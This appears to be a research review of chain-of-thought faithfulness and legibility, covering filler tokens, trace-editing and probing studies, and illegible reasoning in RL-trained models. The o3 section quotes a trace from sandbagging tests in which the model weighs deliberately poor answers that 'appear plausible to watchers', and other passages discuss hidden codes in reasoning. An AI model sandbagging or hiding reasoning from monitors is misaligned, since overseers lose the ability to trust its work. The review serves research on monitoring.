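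Outside researchers can't read the vectors in Claude Opus 4.5, so the evidence for that model is less direct. Baherwani and colleagues told it to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. It did this for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other multiplications stayed at its usual level. The filler apparently helped it check a property of an answer it hadn't written. This check is easy because it requires only the last digits of the two numbers, and filler gave no significant gain under harder conditions. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the same test, but its accuracy on the other multiplications fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. This looks more like a change in whether the model follows the instruction than an improvement in arithmetic.

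Brauer and colleagues chose tasks in which every important step is a number or a name, which the logit lens can find because the vocabulary has tokens for them. None of their models was trained to hide its calculations. The lens can't directly show computation in the attention patterns, or something that no token represents, such as a probability distribution. Brauer and colleagues think a goal or an intent to deceive would be harder to detect, though a capable judge might infer one from related words. So if the lens found nothing on a harder problem, that would be weak evidence that the network wasn't using the filler to compute.

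## Changing or removing parts of a model's own reasoning

Researchers can also cut or edit a model's reasoning trace and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same after a large edit, the model probably didn't need the part that changed. A different answer is harder to interpret, because an odd edit can disrupt the model's processing as well as remove information. Some recent studies avoid this problem by comparing unedited traces.

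### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 reasoning traces per question and altered them in four ways.

| Change to the trace | What the model did next | Explanation under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off after a sentence | Answered at once | The model had settled on its answer before the trace ended |
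| Mistake put into one sentence | Wrote the rest of the trace, then answered | The same |
| Opening sentences reworded | Wrote the rest of the trace, then answered | The exact wording carries a hidden code |
| Whole trace replaced by dots | Answered at once | The extra positions alone produce the uplift |

In one algebra question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2%. In the altered trace, the second figure was 20%, and the model, continuing from there, got 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

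The table below gives the model's accuracy and two scores for how much its answers depended on the trace. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers cut the trace or added a mistake, and 1 means it always changed.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
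| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing a trace changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three science tasks, but more than 60% on AQuA. A trace can also influence answers without improving accuracy much, which rose by only one point on LogiQA. On every task, mistakes in the trace changed more answers than cuts to it did. Part of that difference may be chance, since the model wrote a new ending each time and might have reached a different answer anyway.

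The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, no matter how many were used, and slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of a trace. They add that the model may have done slightly worse because the dots were unlike its training data. Their test was weak on most tasks, since real traces added more than five points only on AQuA. Several larger models have since done better with filler.

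Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, traces changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from traces. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, traces changed fewer answers for larger models and easier problems. A model therefore seems to depend on its trace mostly when it can't solve the problem directly.

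*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reused the tests that cut the reasoning or added mistakes to it. It found that the mistakes changed far more answers when the model had first split the question into smaller ones.

### What the paraphrase test rules out

A trace could read normally but carry a code in its exact wording. For example, a model might write "therefore" after an even intermediate result and "so" after an odd one. Someone who rewrote the trace without knowing this would swap some of these words and destroy the code. If the code produced the uplift, the rewriting would lower accuracy towards the no-trace baseline.

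Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question, which made it less likely to add its own solution. On almost all tasks, the tested model was about as accurate with the paraphrased reasoning as with the original. This is good evidence that the tested model didn't rely on information encoded in its choice of words.

The test can't detect a code that a paraphrase preserves. A model that always wrote 118 in place of 108 would pass, because a careful rewriter would keep the number. Lanham and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the end of each trace, because it usually contains the answer, which a paraphrase would repeat. The tested model wrote that part itself and could have used a code there. As with the dots, AQuA is the only task where reasoning raised accuracy much, so on the other tasks there was little gain for paraphrasing to remove.

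### Invalid reasoning in the prompt's examples

Researchers sometimes cite older prompting experiments as evidence that reasoning needn't be valid. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), the researchers wrote invalid reasoning by hand for every solved example in the prompt, drastically changing the intermediate numbers and facts and the wording around them. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) describes the effect of such examples as small. When *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the 2022 examples with newer models, accuracy barely changed, and GPT-4 still solved 89.5% of the GSM8K problems.

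But only the examples contained nonsense. The model still wrote its own trace for the new problem, and that trace could be sound. The examples seem to have worked mainly by showing the expected format, and *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* explains the result the same way. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh give a fuller account in *Text and Patterns* (2022), arguing that the pattern of the examples prompts the model to write relevant text, which brings up facts the answer needs, such as how many legs an animal has. On that account, wrong examples can still work because the model's own trace supplies the right content.

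### Changing one number in the trace

The most direct evidence that a model uses the values in its trace comes from Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to do long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The model was almost always right with a trace, but without one it had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

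Zhu and colleagues then replaced one number in a finished trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a trial as a success only if the final answer was exactly what correct calculation from the new number would give. For instance, to work out 8493 × 7, the model first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. The researchers changed the carried 2 to a 4, so the next step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451.

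The changes worked more often on the grid problems than on multiplication, where they most often failed because the model took a shortcut. One problem included the step 7967 × 1000, and the researchers changed a carry in it from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product. It had apparently copied 7967, as a person would when multiplying by 1, instead of using the digit-by-digit working in the trace.

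The researchers also retrained the model on altered traces. In one version, they removed words such as "carry" and "digit", leaving lines like "3\*8 4 2". These are hard for a person to follow, but accuracy was about the same and sometimes higher. In another version, a single vector replaced the digits of each intermediate result. This made almost no difference to accuracy in multiplication but lowered it by 9% on one size of grid. When each vector had to cover two neighbouring grid cells, the model had up to three times as much to compute between recorded values. It could still handle values of one or two digits but almost never longer ones.

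So this model needed the intermediate values but not the words. It had also learned a single rigid format for each task and had no other way to solve the larger problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that in ordinary problems it is hard to tell which tokens hold intermediate values.

### Edits that no model would write

When Zhu and colleagues changed numbers in reasoning traces, they kept each number's length and the first digit of longer numbers, so the traces still looked normal. Most edits are much cruder, such as replacing reasoning with dots or inserting a contradiction halfway through a sum. A model has rarely if ever encountered text like this in its own reasoning. If accuracy falls after one of these edits, the model may have lost information it needed, or the unfamiliar text itself may have caused errors.

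Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested how unusual rewritten reasoning is for a model. They used speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and a second accepts or rejects each one based on the probability it assigns to that token. The second model rejected the first token of all 335 long rewrites, even when both models were the same network with different prompts. These rejections show only that the openings were unusual.

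Unnatural edits can also hide an effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared edits with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations from the same point and the researchers select those with the property they want to study. In decision-making tasks, the edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. A deleted step can also seem unimportant just because the model writes it again a few lines later.

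Some measures of faithfulness have the same weakness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a measure from Lanham and colleagues that counts a trace as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. A model would score well even if the dots merely confused it. The paper uses a single group of three dots, following an earlier finding that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

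*LIFT* (2025) points out that cutting a trace short is safer because all the remaining text is the model's own. Researchers can even cut short traces that nobody can read. But a model is still in an unusual position when it has to answer in the middle of a calculation.

Disruption is also a poor explanation for a predictable change in the answer. A confused model might get 8493 × 7 wrong in many ways, but it would rarely give exactly 59,471.

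### Which steps raise the chance of a correct answer

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used resampling to measure the value of each part of a trace. They stop a trace at some point, let the model finish it 128 times, and count how often the answer is right. This estimates what they call the potential of the trace so far:

potential = P(correct answer | question, trace so far).

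If the potential is 20% before a step and 70% after it, the step got the model past something it usually fails at. If the potential stays level, the model could reliably have produced the step anyway, but it may still need to write it down. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model always gets right but can't skip. The measure therefore shows which steps are hard for the model, but not which text it could do without.

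The next table covers traces that ended in a correct answer on AIME 2024, excluding problems that a model always solved. The columns give the share of traces in which the potential took a steady course without falls, rose sharply, rose only at the very end, or fell sharply. A trace can count in more than one column.

| Model | Steady | Sharp rise | Late rise | Sharp fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
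| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

Many of the sharp rises make sense to a reader. In one geometry problem, the potential of Qwen2.5-7B's trace rose when the model identified two sides that had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. It had fallen earlier, when the model tried an inequality that did not help. But the last rise came from a simple calculation that this model often gets wrong for no obvious reason. Steps that look hard to a person may be easy for the model, and vice versa.

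Most correct traces contain text that didn't bring the model closer to the answer. Bachmann and colleagues say that about half of the traces rise steadily, but the shares in their table are lower, from 15% to 45%. They also say that sharp falls are more common in reasoning models, but the table includes only two, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, has almost as many sharp falls as Qwen3-0.6B and more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B.

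When the potential rises only late in a trace, the model has usually made a lucky guess. Qwen3-0.6B once wrote a long trace that looked relevant, but the potential stayed flat throughout. The model then answered 80, which was correct but didn't follow from anything it had written. The content of the trace contributed nothing to the right answer, even though every line was readable.

The researchers also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace. With as little as 20% of the trace, the weaker models solved problems they had previously failed. Qwen3-0.6B benefited from the traces of both Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes quite differently. These traces raised accuracy even though text from another model is less natural to a model than its own, and so should disrupt the answer if it had any effect beyond conveying content.

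### Short and long traces that follow the same plan

If extra token positions accounted for much of the improvement from reasoning, a model should do better when it writes a longer version of the same reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 solved 93.3% of MATH-500 problems when its traces were fairly short, but only 44.4% when they were in the longest tenth. This is probably because models write more when they are struggling, rather than because the extra length lowers accuracy.

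Wang and Reid removed much of this effect by comparing unedited traces for the same question. They sampled many from each of 25 models, then paired a shorter trace with a longer one that followed the same plan and had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, decided whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked a large sample of its decisions. The table gives the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points.

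| Models | Pairs chosen by Qwen3-Next | Pairs chosen by Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, trace length made almost no difference when the plan was the same. DeepSeek's small models gained a little from longer traces, but models that other developers had trained in nearly the same way did not. Wang and Reid say that changing the judge only sharpened their results. This is true of the first two rows, but in the third the difference went from roughly zero to slightly negative. On GSM8K, some models without reasoning training did better with longer traces, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

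Wang and Reid then had a language model label the function of the extra text, without telling it which trace had the right answer. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when the shorter one was. Checking a result was more common when the longer trace was right, both for DeepSeek's small models and for other reasoning models. This fits the idea that the content of extra tokens matters more than their number, although a model that is already on the right track may also be more likely to check its work.

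Because both traces in a pair contain a full solution, the comparison shows that extra positions add little to a complete trace, but it can't show how much of the original improvement came from positions.

### Padding a short trace

In a separate experiment with six models, Wang and Reid tested length more directly. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths, from about 19 words to about 285. They removed the final step so that the tested model couldn't copy the answer. They also padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning.

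Wang and Reid say the padded version is as long as the longest one, but it had only about 119 words. The fair comparison is therefore with a medium version of about 139 words. The differences in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Padded minus short | Medium minus padded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
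| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The medium version beat the padded one in every model. Padding did give Mistral-7B a statistically significant gain of 4.9 points, about a sixth of its gain from the medium version. The abstract's claim that padding recovered none of the benefit of a longer trace therefore holds for five of the models but not for Mistral-7B.

The padding was added to a real 19-word trace, which had already raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over an immediate answer. A model that can read "14 − 5 = 9" in its trace may have little left to compute at the extra positions, so the experiment doesn't conflict with the gains from filler in larger models that answer without any trace. Wang and Reid also compressed models' own traces from about 300 words to about 27 and found no measurable loss on 300 problems. Most of the words in those traces were unnecessary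 as long as the main steps remained.

The longer rewrites may help because they spell out what each number refers to. In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced every number in short and long rewrites with a placeholder, and the advantage of the long ones roughly tripled. Without numbers, a short rewrite contains only placeholders and operators, while a long one still describes someone buying toys and then giving some away. Wang and Reid treat this as a stress test, since no model writes that way.

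Replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. The effect was worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common knowledge. With corrupted traces, models scored close to chance there, 9 to 34 points below their baseline without a trace, so the text was clearly affecting their answers. It is unclear from scores near chance whether the false steps led the models to the wrong answer about half the time or just made their answers close to random.

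### Reading the answer before the trace is finished

Even a natural, valid trace may come too late to influence the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined when the answer can first be read from the internal states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its trace. The first used a probe that combines the network's vectors over all the positions so far. The second cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The third used a separate language model to read the text and report whether it had indicated a final answer yet.

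On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could find a conclusion in the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

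One MMLU question asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant. Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's eventual answer. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. But in a question about Python, the probe first assigned the highest probability to the answer for an older version of the language. It switched 38 steps into the trace, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3.

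Model size had the same kind of effect as in 2023. Among DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on its traces, the probe could generally decode the answer earlier in larger models, and its accuracy started near chance in the smallest.

The answer a probe reads may be only a leaning that later reasoning could still overturn. The forced answers are stronger evidence because they show that the model usually makes the same choice without the rest of the trace. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) adds a causal test of a different decision, whether to call an outside tool. Simple probes predicted this decision before the model's visible reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the network's activations towards or away from a call, the decision often changed, and the trace tended to match the new decision.

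Boppana and colleagues also examined the steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in MMLU traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such steps occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which overstates a roughly twofold difference. The shift inside the network came before the written change of mind in some cases and after it in others.

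A developer can also use the probe to decide when to stop a trace. If DeepSeek-R1 stops once the probe is 95% confident, it keeps 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and uses 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence keeps the same share of accuracy and halves the number of tokens. So even on questions where the model needs its trace, it often keeps writing well after the probe can decode its answer.

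## Illegible reasoning in models trained by reinforcement learning

Some reasoning models write traces that people can't follow, even though nobody edited the traces or taught the models a private vocabulary like Ramji and colleagues' abstract tokens. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the traces to be readable. They range from English mixed with some Chinese to strings of words that seem unrelated to the question. Such text could carry results in a form that only the model can use, give the network extra positions for computation as filler does, or do nothing. In some cases, the illegible text comes from a fault in the software that runs the model.

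### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

An early case is R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1 that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step and rewarded its base model only for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which included several languages, especially those two.

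A reasoning trace that mixes two languages can make perfect sense to someone who reads both. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that DeepSeek didn't measure how far the language drifted, or in which direction. In the paper's own experiments, as reinforcement learning continued, reasoning moved back towards the language that dominated pretraining rather than towards an invented one, and performance in languages with little training data fell severely.

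To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the data for this stage included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language would get a reward of 0.95. DeepSeek says this reward slightly lowered performance. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Adding a second goal to training can make a model slightly worse at the first, so the drop doesn't show that mixed language had helped the model reason.

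### Odd words in o3's traces

Some of the strangest published samples come from tests of o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes several of them. In one, o3 writes about the option of giving deliberately poor answers while aiming to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might check its work. Another contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In a third, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to clear reasoning about its task.

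These samples come from tests of whether the model would deliberately underperform, but the odd words are also common in its reasoning on ordinary questions. On science puzzles, o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in human text, compared with 6,943 times as often in alignment tests. 1a3orn takes this as evidence that o3 wasn't using the word to hide its reasoning, since the word would then be expected more often in the alignment tests.

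One of the researchers who published the samples has since reported that the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from safety training, which followed the main reinforcement learning. Before safety training, o3 already used words in unusual senses but rarely repeated itself at length. The most striking samples may therefore be weak evidence of what training for correct answers does by itself.

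METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar words in traces from GPT-5. A reader of 1a3orn's essay noticed that these traces also contained many blocks of dots, nearly all 16 dots long. As filler, the blocks might let the network do more computation, and their placement might still convey information. Outside researchers can't test this, because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to its models' traces.

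### How training can reinforce gibberish

Meta saw gibberish increase while training its Code World Model, an open-weights model for research on writing code. According to Meta's report, as quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually earns less reward and declines at first, but "it can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially when the model trains on multi-step software engineering tasks.

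The arithmetic of GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, shows how this can happen. Within each group of attempts at a problem, training adjusts the probability of attempt i according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The value applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct one happens to contain a string of nonsense, the nonsense becomes more likely along with the useful reasoning. On a harder problem with only one correct attempt, that attempt gets +3.87.

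If nonsense is unrelated to success, it should also appear in failed attempts, and the increases and decreases in its probability should cancel on average. With only a few correct attempts, they may not cancel, and the model can learn a useless habit by chance. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning match.

### Jose's tests on fourteen models

The most systematic evidence on open models comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). Jose gave GPQA-Diamond science questions to ten models trained to reason by reinforcement learning: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. He also tested four models without this training, including DeepSeek-V3 and two models trained on R1's traces.

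Jose divided the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each one, with higher scores for less legible text. In R1's trace for a chemistry question, the opening is in plain English and scored 1. A later chunk scored 5 and contains "benz Sibelius", apparently in place of benzyne, a molecule in the reaction. The end of the trace scored 8 and contains text like "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", though it also gives an answer.

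Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible traces but always followed them with a legible answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible traces. Since R1 and R1-Zero share its base model, Jose concludes that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility.

Traces were less legible on harder questions. They also usually began legibly and got worse as they went on, so if harder questions lead to longer traces, length may explain part of the effect of difficulty.

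### Cutting traces where they become illegible

Jose tested whether illegible text helps by cutting QwQ's traces where chunks began to score 6 or more and making the model answer immediately. He reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers and concludes that the illegible parts are useful to the model. His summary doesn't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

Like other tests that cut traces short, this one removes everything after the cut. If a trace lapses into nonsense, then recovers and works out the answer in plain English, cutting it at the first nonsense would lower accuracy even if the nonsense had no value. A critic raised this problem in the discussion of Jose's study and suggested deleting only the words that make no sense.

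Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. With smaller chunks, the cut is less likely to fall before good reasoning in the same chunk, but the model still loses any good reasoning that comes later. He also replied that it's hard to tell useless words from useful ones. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the passages, its answer was only that it was confused.

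The critic predicted, with 90% confidence, that a model would lose no more than 3% of its performance if researchers removed the illegible text and then trained the model on the cleaned traces to get it used to them. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as illegible as o3's, but a smaller one than he found in his cutting experiment. He had planned to run such a test but didn't.

He also ran a second test that involved no cutting. He sampled 100 responses from QwQ for each question and compared the legibility of the traces with whether the answers were correct. Responses with more legible traces were correct more often on some questions and less often on others, with an average correlation of 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. Because he compared responses to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions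 can't explain the result.

Jose concludes that illegible reasoning isn't generally better than legible reasoning. It could still be useful. For example, QwQ might write illegible text mostly when an attempt is going badly, and the text might help it recover to about its usual accuracy.

In a comment on Jose's study, another researcher describes giving QwQ complete traces and comparing its accuracy with its average on the same question when it started without one. The researcher reports that less legible traces led to more correct answers, but that the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

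### R1 with another provider

Jose's results for R1 now look unreliable. He ran the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies hosting open models. Targon handled his R1 requests. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and questions but with Novita as the host. The table compares the two sets of responses.

| | Targon | Novita |
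| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and even those that scored 5 were readable. Jose originally reported that 29.4% of the traces scored at least 7, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data and got 20.3% instead.

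Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, but this can damage the model's output. Both hosts apparently used the same 8-bit format, so the format doesn't explain the difference. nostalgebraist calls the gibberish "token soup", almost as if the software had picked words at random from the vocabulary. He has seen badly configured R1 servers produce such text in final answers as well as traces.

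The accuracy figures support this explanation. On questions where the Targon traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, Targon should not have done so much worse. nostalgebraist had no official DeepSeek deployment to compare with, so the exact fault remains unknown.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" in his reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. He accepted that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that his paper didn't support some of its claims. He said he should have checked the model's accuracy with different hosts. He thought the QwQ results, which include the cutting test and the 100-sample test, were probably less sensitive to the host, but he wasn't confident. He also argued that illegible text may help a model reach the right answer even if legible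 text would have helped it more. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun hadn't tested this, but suspected that the gibberish didn't help at all.

### What the legibility scores measure

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reran the R1 experiment and found no gibberish. This rerun used Novita too, so it confirms that R1 is legible on that host but adds little about how R1 behaves on others. New scores for the old traces were close to the original ones, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference between the old and new traces.

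QwQ's reasoning was as illegible as before, or perhaps more so. But when other language models graded the same traces with the same instructions, their scores differed considerably from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, the original grader, also gave worse scores to some traces that people can follow. Traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a bad score, but GPT-4o-mini translated the non-English parts of a random sample and judged almost all of them coherent in context.

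Traces with frequent backtracking also tended to get worse legibility scores, even though a reader can see that a model writing "Wait maybe I messed up" may be confused. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* recommends using such scores only to find traces for people to read, because the scores are too imprecise to show why illegible text appears or how a model uses it.

This weakens the conclusion from QwQ's cut traces. Some of the text that Jose removed may have been sensible reasoning in Chinese, and losing sensible reasoning would lower accuracy. Confusion could also explain some of the link between difficulty and illegibility, since a model is likely to revise its reasoning more often on a hard question. Neither effect would require the model to reason in text that has no ordinary meaning.

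### Rival explanations

1a3orn's typology lists six possible causes of strange traces and what we would expect to see from each. One is deliberate concealment, which is less likely for o3 given the frequencies of "marinade". The table lists the other five and faulty serving, which the R1 rerun revealed.

| Explanation | If researchers removed the strange text | Other predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
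| Faulty serving | Accuracy would not fall | The text disappears with a properly configured host, and accuracy may improve |
| Leftover tokens, rewarded by accident | Accuracy would fall slightly or not at all | The network's later computation depends little on these tokens |
| A break from repetitive reasoning | Accuracy would fall somewhat | The text comes in large blocks, and less often in models that can use tools |
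| A more efficient language | Accuracy would fall a lot | Word frequencies follow a pattern similar to that of human languages |
| Random drift in language | No clear prediction | Training the model to use normal language costs nothing |
| Conflicting learned habits | No clear prediction | The text appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

Meta's observation is consistent with the gibberish being leftover tokens, although the gibberish might also have helped some attempts succeed. Jose favours a related idea, that the tokens contain no reasoning but still trigger the network's next useful computation. He cites a finding that reinforcement learning can work better when it ignores the most predictable 80% of tokens. If a few tokens drive most of the learning, the text around them could deteriorate without much effect on the reward.

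Caleb Biddulph, whose earlier post gave Jose the term "vestigial reasoning", objected that vestigial tokens are by definition useless. He also showed why a drop in accuracy after removing them can be misleading. His model judged loan applications with 99.5% accuracy, and still got 81.3% when he made it answer immediately. He attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, not to the loss of any reasoning in the trace.

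Small models trained on R1's traces provide a clearer example of useless text. When researchers made the models' word choices much more random during reinforcement learning, nonsense spread through the traces while accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose. The models kept reasoning coherently between the nonsense words and seemed to ignore them. The researchers judged that the words were ignored mainly by reading the traces, and did not measure accuracy with the nonsense removed.

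The idea of a more efficient language doesn't explain o3's loops well, because repeating a word ten times doesn't save space, though the repetitions could act as filler. Milder forms of shorthand look more like compression. DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long traces, drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names late in its traces. But its abbreviation of "Dog" to "Dg" takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

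V3.2 therefore seems to imitate the way people write notes, whether or not this saves tokens. Its occasional Chinese words include a spelling mistake that people make when typing Chinese phonetically. Someone who knows the conventions can still read the text.

Words can also change meaning gradually. 1a3orn suggests that o3's use of "watchers" may be a first step, in which a model gives an ordinary word a slightly special sense. If many words changed this way, the trace might eventually become unreadable even though the model still used each word consistently. Some commenters thought "watchers" needed no such explanation, because its normal meaning already fits people who read a trace.

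Random drift could produce the same changes without making the reasoning more efficient. 1a3orn thinks drift can't be the whole explanation, because training models to use ordinary language seems to make them perform somewhat worse. DeepSeek's result supports this only weakly, because the drop in performance was small and came from rewarding the model for using one language, which may have little to do with strange uses of English words.

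A model stuck in repetitive reasoning may do better after a block of unrelated words, because its old ideas are then further back in the text. Reinforcement learning could reward such a block even though the words have nothing to do with the problem. This idea comes from o3's trace about going insane, but one sample in which good reasoning follows repetition can't show that the repetition helped, since the model might have recovered anyway.

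These causes can combine. 1a3orn suggests that strange tokens may start as accidents, then prove useful for leaving an unproductive line of reasoning, and later become part of the reasoning. The same test might therefore give different results at different stages of a model's training.

### How legible newer models are

The evidence for 2026 models is thin, because developers of the leading closed models generally don't release full reasoning traces. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that Apollo Research found about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

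Claude's traces looked legible in Jose's tests, and he took this as evidence that a model can perform very well without strange language. Their legibility is weaker evidence about what happens when training doesn't act directly on the trace, because Anthropic has reportedly said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the traces of models before Claude 4.5, and that later models began by training on traces from those earlier models.

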